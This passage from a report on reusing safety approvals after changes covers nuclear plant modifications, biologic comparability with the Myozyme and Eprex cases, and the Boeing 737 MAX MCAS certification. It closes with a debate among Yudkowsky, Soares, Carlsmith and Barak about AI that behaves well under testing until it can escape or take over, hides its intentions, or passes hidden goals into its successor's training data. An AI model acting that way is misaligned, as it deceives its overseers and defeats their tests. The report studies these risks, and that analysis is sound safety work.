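- create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
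- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel;
- depart from a method that the report uses to analyse the plant's safety.

Suppose an owner replaces three separate electrical controllers with three that run the same software. Each new controller may be more reliable than the one it replaces, so the change could meet the criterion on likelihood. But a software fault could disable all three at once. If the safety report assumes that only one controller fails at a time, the change makes possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report, so it needs approval.

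The criteria concern whether the change would make the existing safety analysis wrong, which is a more useful question than whether the new plant is similar to the old one in general. It can be answered only if that analysis already lists the possible accidents, how likely they are and how bad they would be. An AI developer without such a list would have trouble applying the word "minimal".

Under the rule, a series of minimal increases could also add up, because owners compare each change with the updated safety report, which includes their earlier changes. The criterion on barriers limits this, since altering a barrier's design limit always requires approval.

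### Why the argument worked for reactors

Test results from the first AP1000 could be reused even though the design was not frozen. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse and Southern identified many changes while building Vogtle that departed from the certified design and needed licence amendments. The January 2019 approval was amendment number 151 to Vogtle 3's licence, though not every amendment concerned the design. Only the parts that affected each test had to stay the same. For the core makeup tank test, these were the tanks and three sets of pipes.

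Engineers have to understand the physics to know which parts matter. The flow from a core makeup tank depends on height, temperature, density and pipe resistance, and engineers can calculate the effect of changing any of them. A count of successful plants alone would give far less confidence. By the previous section's formula for a developer's track record, three successes out of three would leave a one-in-five chance of the next plant failing. For the seven tests run only on the first plant, the chance would be one in three. The NRC could accept tests on so few plants because it also had the earlier experiments, the models and the inspections.

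An AI developer can similarly keep a filter unchanged, but no one can yet confirm by inspection that retraining has not changed the parts of a model responsible for honest behaviour.

Even for reactors, the reference plant can change. According to Power Magazine, Westinghouse's latest revision of the design document makes Vogtle 4, as built, the standard reference for new AP1000s. But Vogtle 4 did not run the nine special tests and relied instead on those done at Sanmen or Haiyang. A future plant would therefore be relying on the Chinese tests indirectly, unless its owner compared the relevant parts directly with the Chinese plants.

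A plant owner saves money by leaving out a test, so it also matters who judges whether the plants are alike. Before the Vogtle requests, MDEP had published 21 preconditions for relying on another plant's test. Its 2021 review found that Vogtle met 11 of them, partly met 2 and did not meet 3, while the other 5 did not apply. One unmet condition was a statement from Westinghouse that later plants didn't need to repeat the tests. Another was some consideration of the experience that operators would lose by not running them. The third was an independent panel of experts to oversee tests of critical safety functions and report on whether the results applied elsewhere.

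The regulators concluded that none of the three had been necessary for safety, and suggested making the panel optional. The NRC was one of these regulators, so they were partly judging their own work. There is little sign that Southern picked only favourable results, because it asked to rely on all nine tests and all nine had succeeded. The NRC had inspectors at Sanmen for several of the tests and could examine the underlying records. A regulator without such access would need the panel much more.

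## Medicines: when a new production run makes a different product

Engineers can list the few dimensions that determine how water moves through an AP1000's tanks, but makers of biological medicines have no comparable list. A biological medicine is a large molecule, usually a protein, that living cells produce inside a tank called a bioreactor. The cells attach chains of sugar to many of these proteins, and the chains vary with the conditions in the tank. Even molecules from the same batch differ, and a company that moves to a bigger tank or a new factory can't expect exactly the same mixture. It then has to show that the clinical trials it ran on the old product still apply to the new one.

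The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) sets out how to do this. The guideline, known as Q5E, comes from ICH, where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. It applies only when a manufacturer changes its own process and can test the old and new products against each other.

### The comparability exercise

The manufacturer begins by describing the old and new processes side by side and working out which later steps each change could affect. It then chooses its tests and decides what results will count as "highly similar". Only after that does it compare the products, on these attributes:

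| Attribute | What the manufacturer compares |
|---|---|
| Physical and chemical properties | The protein's size, make-up and folded shape |
| Biological activity | What the product does in laboratory tests of its function |
| Immunochemical properties | For antibodies and products based on them, how they bind to their targets |
| Purity | Unwanted variants, residues from the process and contamination from outside |
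| Stability | How the product breaks down in storage, including under heat or other stress |

Q5E recommends measuring an attribute by more than one method where necessary. Each method should rely on a different physical or biological principle, so that one may detect a difference that another misses. Manufacturers also have to check that their old tests still work on the new product. For example, a test for leftover cell proteins may not detect the different ones that a new process leaves behind.

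The tests a company runs on every batch before sale are generally not enough, because the company chose them to confirm routine quality rather than to describe the product fully. An AI lab would have the same problem if its light check consisted of the benchmarks it already runs on every model.

Two products can be "highly similar" without being identical, as long as existing knowledge is good enough to predict that the differences won't make the medicine less safe or less effective. The decision therefore depends on both the measurements and how well the manufacturer understands what each attribute does in patients. Q5E also warns that the products may not be comparable if the new one looks significantly safer or more effective, although a regulator might still accept the change.

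The comparison can end in five ways:

- The products are highly similar and the manufacturer foresees no harm, so they are comparable.
- The products look highly similar, but the tests could not have detected some differences that matter. The manufacturer should consider further laboratory tests, or studies in animals or people.
- The tests find some differences, but the manufacturer can justify from experience and data that they are harmless. The products are still comparable.
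- The tests find some differences and the manufacturer can't rule out harm. It should consider studies in animals or people.
- The differences are so large that the products are not comparable, and the guideline gives no further advice.

If a manufacturer has found a difference and can't rule out harm, Q5E says more laboratory data on the same attributes is unlikely to help much. The manufacturer already knows the products differ and needs to find out what the difference does in the body.

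How much animal or clinical work this takes depends on the medicine. Manufacturers need more evidence if they don't know how the medicine works, or if a slightly higher dose would be harmful. Unwanted immune reactions may be more likely when patients take a medicine for years, or when it is injected under the skin rather than into a vein. Because patients vary, the manufacturer may have to separately consider each disease the medicine treats.

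*Nonclinical comparability studies of recombinant human arylsulfatase A addressing manufacturing process changes* (Wright, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes animal tests of an enzyme being developed for a rare inherited disease of the nervous system, after a new process had changed the enzyme's sugars. The researchers compared the effects of the old and new versions in mice, measured how each moved through monkeys' bodies, and traced where each went in rats. They also gave monkeys repeated doses of the new version to look for toxic effects.

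The timing of a change also affects how much work the manufacturer must do. A change before the first animal studies raises few questions, because all the later studies will use the new product. If a company changes its process late in development and plans no more clinical trials, it needs a comparison as thorough as the one required for a medicine already on sale. An AI lab that adds a round of training after its main safety tests is in this second position. Under Q5E, manufacturers should also look back over a series of changes for gradual drift in the product.

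### Myozyme and Lumizyme: a difference that regulators could measure

People with Pompe disease lack an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar, so glycogen builds up in their muscles and, in babies, enlarges the heart. Genzyme makes a replacement enzyme, alglucosidase alfa, in hamster cells, which can attach sugar chains to it at seven sites. *Glycoproteomics of a Single Protein* explains that some of these chains must carry a chemical group called mannose-6-phosphate, which receptors in the patient's cells use to take the enzyme to the glycogen. The study found tens of thousands of versions of the medicine with different sugar chains.

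In April 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the enzyme under the name Myozyme, but only as made in a 160-litre bioreactor. The European regulator approved it that month, but only as made in a 2,000-litre bioreactor, according to BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008). The smaller bioreactor couldn't make enough for every American patient, so Genzyme asked the FDA to accept the larger scale as well. By late April 2008 the FDA had refused because, it said, the two products had different carbohydrate structures (quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Genzyme gets biosimilar rejection, builds R&D plant*). Genzyme would have to apply separately for approval of the 2,000-litre product.

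The FDA had reason to worry about the sugars. According to *Mannose-6-phosphate glycan for lysosomal targeting*, the amount of mannose-6-phosphate has often determined how well enzymes of this kind work. But a difference in sugars doesn't always affect patients. The same review compares two enzymes for Fabry disease, a related condition. One worked better in mice, possibly because it carried more mannose-6-phosphate. A clinical study found no significant difference between them, though with only 34 patients it could easily have missed a real one.

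Genzyme's evidence for the new application came from a trial in 90 people whose disease had begun after infancy. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the 2010 label, describes the trial. Sixty patients received the enzyme and 30 received a placebo, every other week for 18 months, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were getting. Two patients on the enzyme left because of severe allergic reactions.

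BioCentury's *FDA panel backs Myozyme 2000 L* (2008) reports that in October 2008 a committee of outside advisers voted 16 to 1 that Genzyme had shown the 2,000-litre product to be safe and effective. The members favoured approving it for late-onset disease at any age. But the FDA sent the application back in November 2009 and did not approve the product, now called Lumizyme, until May 2010.

The approval covered patients aged eight and over who had late-onset disease and whose hearts were not enlarged. Doctors could prescribe Lumizyme only through a restricted programme, partly because the disease can progress quickly in younger children and nobody had tested the product on them in a controlled trial. The youngest trial participant to receive the enzyme was 16, so even this cautious approval extended the results to children half that age.

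By then Genzyme had moved to 4,000-litre bioreactors. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) says that European regulators approved the 4,000-litre product for all patients because physical and chemical tests showed it was comparable to the 2,000-litre product. The FDA seems to have accepted the same step, because Genzyme first applied for approval of the 2,000-litre product but the Lumizyme that the FDA approved came from the 4,000-litre bioreactors. However, the FDA would not accept the step up from 160 litres on laboratory evidence. American and European regulators shared guidelines on comparability, as the lawyer Lincoln Tsang pointed out in Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*, but such guidelines leave the final judgement to each regulator.

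Genzyme then tried to compare the products made at the two scales in babies. It planned to enrol 24, giving the 160-litre product to those in the United States and the 4,000-litre product to those elsewhere, and to measure the change in their heart muscle after a year. Even a complete trial could not easily have separated the effect of the product from differences in medical care between countries. Genzyme had treated only four babies, one of them with the 4,000-litre product, when the FDA made the trial unnecessary by approving Lumizyme for patients of all ages on 1 August 2014. The restricted programme ended too, according to *FDA Expands Approval of Lumizyme to treat Pompe Disease Patients* (2014).

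The European regulator concluded that four babies were too few to show whether the products were comparable, so the FDA must have relied on other evidence. BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014) quotes the FDA as calling the products "chemically and biochemically comparable". According to the European report, the FDA also found them clinically comparable.

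More than six years passed between the FDA's refusal and this finding, and during that time American babies depended on the scarce 160-litre supply. The refusal may still have been reasonable, since the FDA knew that the sugars differed and could affect treatment. It took a similar position on another enzyme, Vimizim. The maker, BioMarin, had too little data to prove that the products of its trial and commercial sites were different. According to The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA To Genzyme*, the FDA replied that failing to prove a difference didn't show the products were the same, which is also why equivalence tests are used.

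### Eprex: a difference that nobody was looking for

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many people with kidney failure need it because their kidneys no longer make enough of their own. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States as Eprex, which contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabilizer. In 1998 the European Union directed the company to stop using albumin, and the company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like additive. Pharmaceutical Science & Technology News reports that the European Union intended the change to make Eprex safer.

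Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against the medicine, and such antibodies can also block the body's own erythropoietin. The condition remained rare, but the change of formulation seems to have raised its incidence 10- to 20-fold. Dialysis centres in France noticed the increase first, and centres elsewhere noticed it over the next six years. Cases peaked in 2001 and 2002, three to four years after the change.

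An ordinary clinical trial would almost certainly have missed the problem. Suppose the condition had risen from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 patients a year. Researchers would have had to follow about 30,000 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would not have shown that the rate had risen. The Lumizyme trial, with 60 patients on the enzyme for 18 months, would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a case. Patients usually fell ill only after months or years of treatment, which delayed detection further.

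Finding the cause was also difficult. McKoy, Stonecash and colleagues list three factors that investigators blamed: the formulation without albumin, injection under the skin, and uncoated rubber stoppers in the syringes. Chemists examining prefilled syringes traced unexpected signals in their measurements to organic compounds from the rubber. The compounds appeared in syringes that contained polysorbate 80 and had uncoated stoppers, but not in syringes with coated stoppers or in those with uncoated stoppers and the old albumin formulation.

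*The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (2005) identified these compounds as the most probable cause. This explanation fits all three suspected factors if polysorbate drew the compounds out of the rubber and injection under the skin made an immune reaction to the mixture more likely. It isn't certain, and other researchers suspected silicone lubricant in the syringes. Cases fell quickly after regulators changed their advice on storing, handling and injecting the medicine, and the company also began supplying coated stoppers. Because so much changed, we can't tell from the fall in cases which change was responsible.

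The stoppers had not caused this problem while the medicine contained albumin. A company that checked only whether the new formulation kept epoetin stable would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI lab might find that its model is unchanged and that a new browser works as intended, but still miss a failure that occurs only when the model uses the browser.

Q5E, which took effect in 2005, tells manufacturers to identify new impurities where possible and warns that substances from a container can affect a medicine during storage. A company following this advice might have found the rubber compounds before selling the new syringes, but it would still have needed to know, or at least suspect, that they could provoke an immune reaction.

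### What monitoring has to catch

The FDA could question Lumizyme because researchers already knew that sugars affected how well the enzyme worked, but nobody knew to check Eprex for compounds from the stoppers. Comparing two products is reliable only to the extent that people know which attributes cause harm, so regulators also monitor patients after a medicine goes on sale. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have harmed someone.

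Monitoring worked with Eprex partly because investigators could tell which brand each patient had received, and saw that the cases were concentrated in one. An AI developer would similarly need to record which version of a model, with which tools and safeguards, produced each result. A popular model handles so many tasks that even a rare failure may turn up within days. But someone has to recognise it as a failure, which is harder if the model hides its mistakes. Monitoring is also a poor defence against a harm so severe that one case would be unacceptable.

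### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A manufacturer that expects to change its process can ask a regulator to approve a plan in advance. The plan describes the change, the tests and the acceptable results. In the United States it is called a *comparability protocol*, and European regulators accept similar plans. If the new product meets the plan's criteria, the manufacturer can usually introduce the change through a faster procedure. If the product fails, the manufacturer can't use the protocol to justify the change.

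A company planning to double the size of its bioreactors might agree to test several consecutive batches from the new ones. The protocol could set limits for the amount of mannose-6-phosphate on each molecule and for how much enzyme cells take up in the laboratory, and say what the company must do if a batch falls outside them. The company then can't widen a limit after seeing a disappointing result, and the regulator can't add requirements merely because it dislikes the outcome. New evidence of harm would still be a good reason to reconsider.

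An AI lab could make a similar agreement with a regulator before a new round of training, settling which tasks to use, how many trials to run, how large a difference to accept and which results would require a full assessment. This would work best for a change the lab understands well, such as a new version of a filter. It would work less well for training meant to give a model new abilities, because the lab would have to choose the tests before knowing what those abilities were. The agreement could also omit a test that nobody knew was needed. If Johnson & Johnson had written a protocol for removing albumin from Eprex in 1997, it would probably have specified tests of the epoetin and the polysorbate but not the stoppers.

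## The Boeing 737 MAX: an approval carried over a changed function

Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX more power to push the aircraft's nose down, but kept relying on a safety assessment of the weaker version. Nobody knew to check the stoppers when Johnson & Johnson changed Eprex, whereas Boeing knew what it was changing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

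### How a new model inherits an old approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a *type certificate*. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually have the certificate amended, and the FAA's findings about the old model then carry over to the new one. Section 21.19 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*) requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

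Section 21.101, the *changed product rule*, covers amended certificates. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the manufacturer must show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the safety rules in force when it applied. It doesn't have to re-examine the rest of the aircraft. Even a changed part is allowed to meet an older edition of a rule if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, or that the newer edition would be impractical or add little to safety. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions used to certify the earlier aircraft no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with relevant earlier ones.

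The Department of Transportation explained in 2000 that the rule was a response to manufacturers producing fewer completely new designs and more revisions of old ones. At first, manufacturers had to show that the "changed product" met the rules. In 2012 the FAA narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affects. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the agency had never intended manufacturers to recertify the whole aircraft.

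The FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending the certificate it first issued for the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the plane's 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing applied for the amended certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review the approval of the flight controls. According to the team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules, some dating from 1967 and some from after Boeing's application, and about 40 regulations applied only with exceptions.

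### MCAS before and after the change

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added it because the size and position of the MAX's engines made the plane handle differently from earlier 737s. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the plane tended to pitch up further. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

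Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and had already used a version of it on a military tanker. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. They wrote that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

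| | MCAS as first assessed | MCAS as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | High | High and low |
| Maximum stabiliser movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach the maximum at 0.27 degrees a second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Documented safety analysis of this version | Yes | None found by the Joint Authorities Technical Review |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the gap through successive revisions of the software's requirements. Boeing analysed Revision C, which contained only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the safety assessment after Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case. That judgement had some basis, because a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed, but Boeing had also allowed the stabiliser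 to move about four times as far at low speed.

### The assumptions that Boeing kept

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In that time the stabiliser would move slightly more than 1 degree, which Boeing expected the pilot to be able to overcome. Under the original limit, a slow response would have made little difference to a single activation, because MCAS would have stopped after about two seconds. Boeing kept its four-second assumption under the new limit, even though a slow response now mattered much more, because the stabiliser could keep moving for another five seconds after the pilot was supposed to have responded.

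Boeing also assumed that pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each activation, so it concluded that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one. But if a pilot undid only part of each movement, the nose-down push could build up.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, this rating meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore never tested the full 2.5 degrees, or repeated mistaken activations, in a simulator. Those tests might have shown the rating was too low.

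The MAX used the same sensors as the previous 737 to measure the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. Before MCAS, a false reading from one of them could not move the stabiliser in this way. Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only what it considered the worst case, in which the sensor on one side failed completely and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed how dangerous a single false reading had become.

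The changed product rule did not draw attention to the sensors either, because MCAS had no effect on them and they were therefore not an "area affected by the change". But a false sensor reading could set MCAS off. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change". An AI lab could make the same mistake by letting a new model act automatically on the output of an old classifier that had only advised human reviewers. The classifier would make the same errors as before, without anyone checking for them.

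### What Boeing told the FAA

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. In early meetings with the FAA, Boeing presented MCAS "briefly with limited details", according to The Columbian's account of the timeline. AIN (2020) adds that Boeing described MCAS as a modification of the existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore concentrated on changes it thought were riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

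Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the 2016 increase in MCAS's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Even an engineer looking for the change to MCAS would have had trouble finding it. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which left out important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed information about MCAS from the draft pilot manual at about the time it extended the system, so the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed were not fully aware of what MCAS did.

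The FAA had also handed much of the work to Boeing. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and later delegated it to Boeing. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

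FAA staff raised one of the right concerns, that the many differences between the MAX and its predecessor might together require more pilot training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that its earlier amended certificates had set no precedent for considering changes together, and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

### The crashes and the investigations

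Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing and the FAA had not adequately considered the chance that MCAS would cause pilots to lose control. They also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists a malfunctioning sensor and poor pilot training among the contributing factors.

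On 7 November the FAA ordered operators to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moves without a command. Safety still depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding correctly. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded from the preliminary accident reports that both crashes appeared to involve an interaction between the sensors and MCAS. Neither crew had responded as Boeing had assumed pilots would.

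The review team nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate and which regulations applied. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in a report that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". They also blamed management failures at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two senior Republicans had said, in a statement carried by AJOT, that the FAA had followed its process and that it and Boeing now needed to re-evaluate their assumptions.

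### Whether reuse was at fault

There are good reasons to approve aircraft in increments. Decades of flight have already exposed many of the faults in existing parts, and pilots have less to learn than they would with a completely new aircraft. Boeing used the second reason to win exceptions from newer rules on cockpit alerts, saying that differences between the MAX and earlier 737s could confuse pilots who moved between them.

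The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged the process effective for "discrete changes". It found that the new electronically controlled spoilers appeared to meet the relevant flight requirements, and it accepted the certification for flying in icy conditions. It also had no concerns about the high-speed part of MCAS in normal operation. It cited a worldwide record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, but that figure combines new and amended designs, so it isn't evidence that amending a certificate is as safe as certifying a design from scratch.

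The benefits of keeping an old design also depend on who will use it. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have flown the previous model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. The review team found no criteria for deciding when a design has become too old to support newer safety improvements.

The larger fault with MCAS was the failure to notice that the first assessment no longer applied. That assessment specified how far MCAS would move the stabiliser, and Boeing then raised the limit to about four times that figure. Anyone who compared the two numbers could have seen the problem.

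The changed product rule didn't require anyone to make that comparison. It covers differences from an already approved aircraft, but Boeing extended MCAS while the MAX was still being certified. The rule's provision on assumptions that no longer hold helps decide which edition of the safety rules a manufacturer must meet, but doesn't require the manufacturer to redo an analysis. The rule for American reactors would have been closer to what was needed, because it requires owners to get approval for a change that could give a malfunction a different result.

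An updated assessment might still have passed the stronger version. If pilots responded within four seconds, as assumed, the stabiliser would move only about 1 degree, whether its limit was 2.5 degrees or 10. But that assumption was unsound from the start. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and wait a set time before correcting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting those times, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

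A faulty sensor could also set off other warnings in the cockpit, and Boeing had not adequately considered how these might distract the crew. Delay made recovery harder, because the force needed to turn the stabiliser back by hand grew with speed and with how far it had moved. To discover all this, Boeing would have had to test the whole failure on ordinary crews, with the other warnings sounding.

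An AI lab can record a limit like the 0.6 degrees, such as how much an agent may spend without a person's approval, and require a new assessment when it raises that limit. It would be harder to find out how quickly a tired employee would notice that the agent was misusing the money.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 of the act covers changed aircraft, and in April 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee to consider the section's requirements and whether new rules were needed. The committee reported that December, and the FAA asked it for more detail. The committee's further recommendations are in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (8 July 2026).

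One recommendation is to define "assumptions used for certification" more clearly. Another is for manufacturers to use a standard method repeatedly during a project to find the areas a change affects. That method might have caught the extension of MCAS if Boeing had been required to repeat it after each change made during flight testing.

The committee also proposed that the FAA decide whether an aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing the finished aircraft with a "reference type design". The FAA now judges how extensive the proposed change is. The new comparison could make it harder for a manufacturer to reach a very different design through a series of modest changes, depending on which earlier design the FAA chose as the reference.

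Other countries' regulators objected that the committee's first definition of a "product level change" was imprecise and might weaken the rule by leading to fewer findings that a change was significant. The committee simplified the definition in response.

These were only recommendations. In August 2026, more than five years after the act, the eCFR text of the changed product rule still required manufacturers to examine only "the change and areas affected by the change".

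## Whether a dangerous model's good conduct predicts its successor's

No single number describes a model's conduct the way 0.6 degrees described MCAS. Researchers disagree about whether good behaviour in one model is a reason to expect it from a more capable one. Some doubt that tests on harmless models can predict even the first dangerous model's behaviour. Others think models change gradually enough for a lab to foresee problems.

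### Before and after a model becomes dangerous

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the fact that developers must align an AI (make it pursue the goals they intend) before it is able to overpower them. The alignment then has to hold when the AI has a realistic chance of taking over. Nobody could test that condition earlier, because the AI had no such chance and correctly saw this.

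They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of your town to see whether he would be safe as the real dictator of your country. Bob may behave well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army.

A lab could try to fool a weaker model into believing that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such a model is, by definition, weak enough to be fooled, and that it is reacting to a fake weapon instead of one it built and understands in detail. They accept that a good theory of how the AI thinks could make up for these differences, as good theories have let engineers get space probes right the first time. But they think AI researchers have nothing like such a theory.

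A lab can train and test a model only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited harm, but it then relies on the model to behave well where it could cause a catastrophe. If the model doesn't, the lab may get no second attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of a series on the alignment problem.

Carlsmith doesn't think this is necessarily very hard in itself. He is confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. And the model only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

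The problem is harder for AI because labs can't always judge whether a model did a complicated task honestly, can't always produce the behaviour they want, and understand little of what happens inside the model. The model may also act to undermine the tests. Normally, if a system trained in one kind of situation also behaves well in a second, a developer has some reason to expect the same in a third. That reasoning is much weaker if the system can identify which situations the lab can safely test and behaves well only until it meets one the lab can't.

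### From the first dangerous model to the second

These arguments mainly concern the first hazardous run. A lab that has completed one without disaster has better evidence, because the model may have had real opportunities to do severe harm and not taken them. Carlsmith calls success at this stage "meaningful evidence" that the lab's approach works, and adds that a safe and capable model could help with the next one. But he counts each later move into new dangerous situations as a separate "try", which the lab must also get right.

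The first model's restraint might not carry over to its successor even if both have the same tendencies. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI will sometimes pass up an opportunity because it expects a better one later. Suppose the first model waits because it has only a 10% chance of escaping unnoticed, but its successor is better at hacking and tries because it has a 90% chance. Both follow the same policy of acting only when they are likely to succeed, but a lab that relied on the first model's restraint would wrongly expect the second to wait too.

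Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter successor's internals to differ from those of the AI researchers studied, so applying the old findings to it means relying on an untested theory of how minds change from one model to the next. Carlsmith worries most about moves into danger that coincide with a rise in capability, because new abilities can create problems that nobody could have studied beforehand.

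As models become more capable, the lab also has fewer safe ways to test them. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently skilled hacker may be dangerous to run on most available computer systems, and a sufficiently skilled manipulator may be dangerous to talk to. The lab would then want to rely on the reference model's results because it could no longer repeat the tests safely. But this is also when the two models' opportunities differ most.

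### The case from gradual change

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A Non Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2025) that a lab will have a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more, rather than a single jump from safe models to dangerous ones. The lab would then only have to reason from the problems it has already seen to the next one, never from a harmless assistant to a world dictator. In his version of the story, Bob does an intern's work, then manages a team, then becomes mayor of a town and later runs a province. Barak thinks it very unlikely that every Bob would hide its intentions perfectly, since the models aren't perfect at anything else. He expects misconduct to do visible and growing harm long before any model could kill everyone.

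The steps between models can be small by some measures. Barak cites METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, a successor released six weeks after the reference model could handle tasks about 17% longer. If the length doubled every four months, the figure would be about 27%. Barak adds that defences improve too, since people can use AI for security and for research on controlling AI.

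This is the best general argument for reusing conduct results, because it applies to each step between models, not only to the first dangerous one. But it doesn't support skipping the tests. Labs can see a gradual change only if they keep measuring, and Barak says they must do so as models grow. He also doesn't think AI will be safe by default. He expects humanity to have many chances to get safety right, but thinks it is capable of wasting all of them.

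Critics replied that conduct can change suddenly even when capability doesn't. A commenter on Barak's post imagines an AI that will try to take over only once it estimates its chance of success at 23%. Its estimate rises by one percentage point a day, so it behaves perfectly for 22 days. The lab might expose it earlier by tricking it into overestimating its chances by 5 points. But the AI would then make its attempt on day 18 with a real 18% chance of success, a risk no lab should accept to get a measurement.

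Barak answered that this treats AI as a single entity that cares only about taking over. In practice, many copies run at once, several companies have models of similar ability, and some copies would be caught. If each of 500 copies had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, because they would tend to make the same judgement for the same reasons. The lab could therefore learn less from 500 copies than it would if they were independent.

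Another commenter described a case in which models can reliably hide their intentions above some level of capability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only models that deceive badly, which may differ in important ways from the ones they need to understand. Barak agreed that deception is among the harder things to study but thought current models could still teach researchers something useful.

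The number of successive models also matters. One reply to Barak compares the situation to a repeated game in which you can lose only once. If each new model had a 98% chance of preserving its predecessor's good conduct, the chance that ten successive models would all preserve it would be about 82%. After 34 models it would be about 50%, and a lab that released one every six weeks would reach that point in about four years. Barak would say that these chances aren't fixed, because the lab learns from each failure it survives.

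Better oversight might make the successor more likely to behave well, but only if the model that helps with it is trustworthy. A lab can use its current model to look for faults in the next one and to write some of the next one's training data. Another commenter suggested that a current model with hidden goals might pass them on through that data. An undetected error in the first assessment would then affect both the successor and the tools for checking it.

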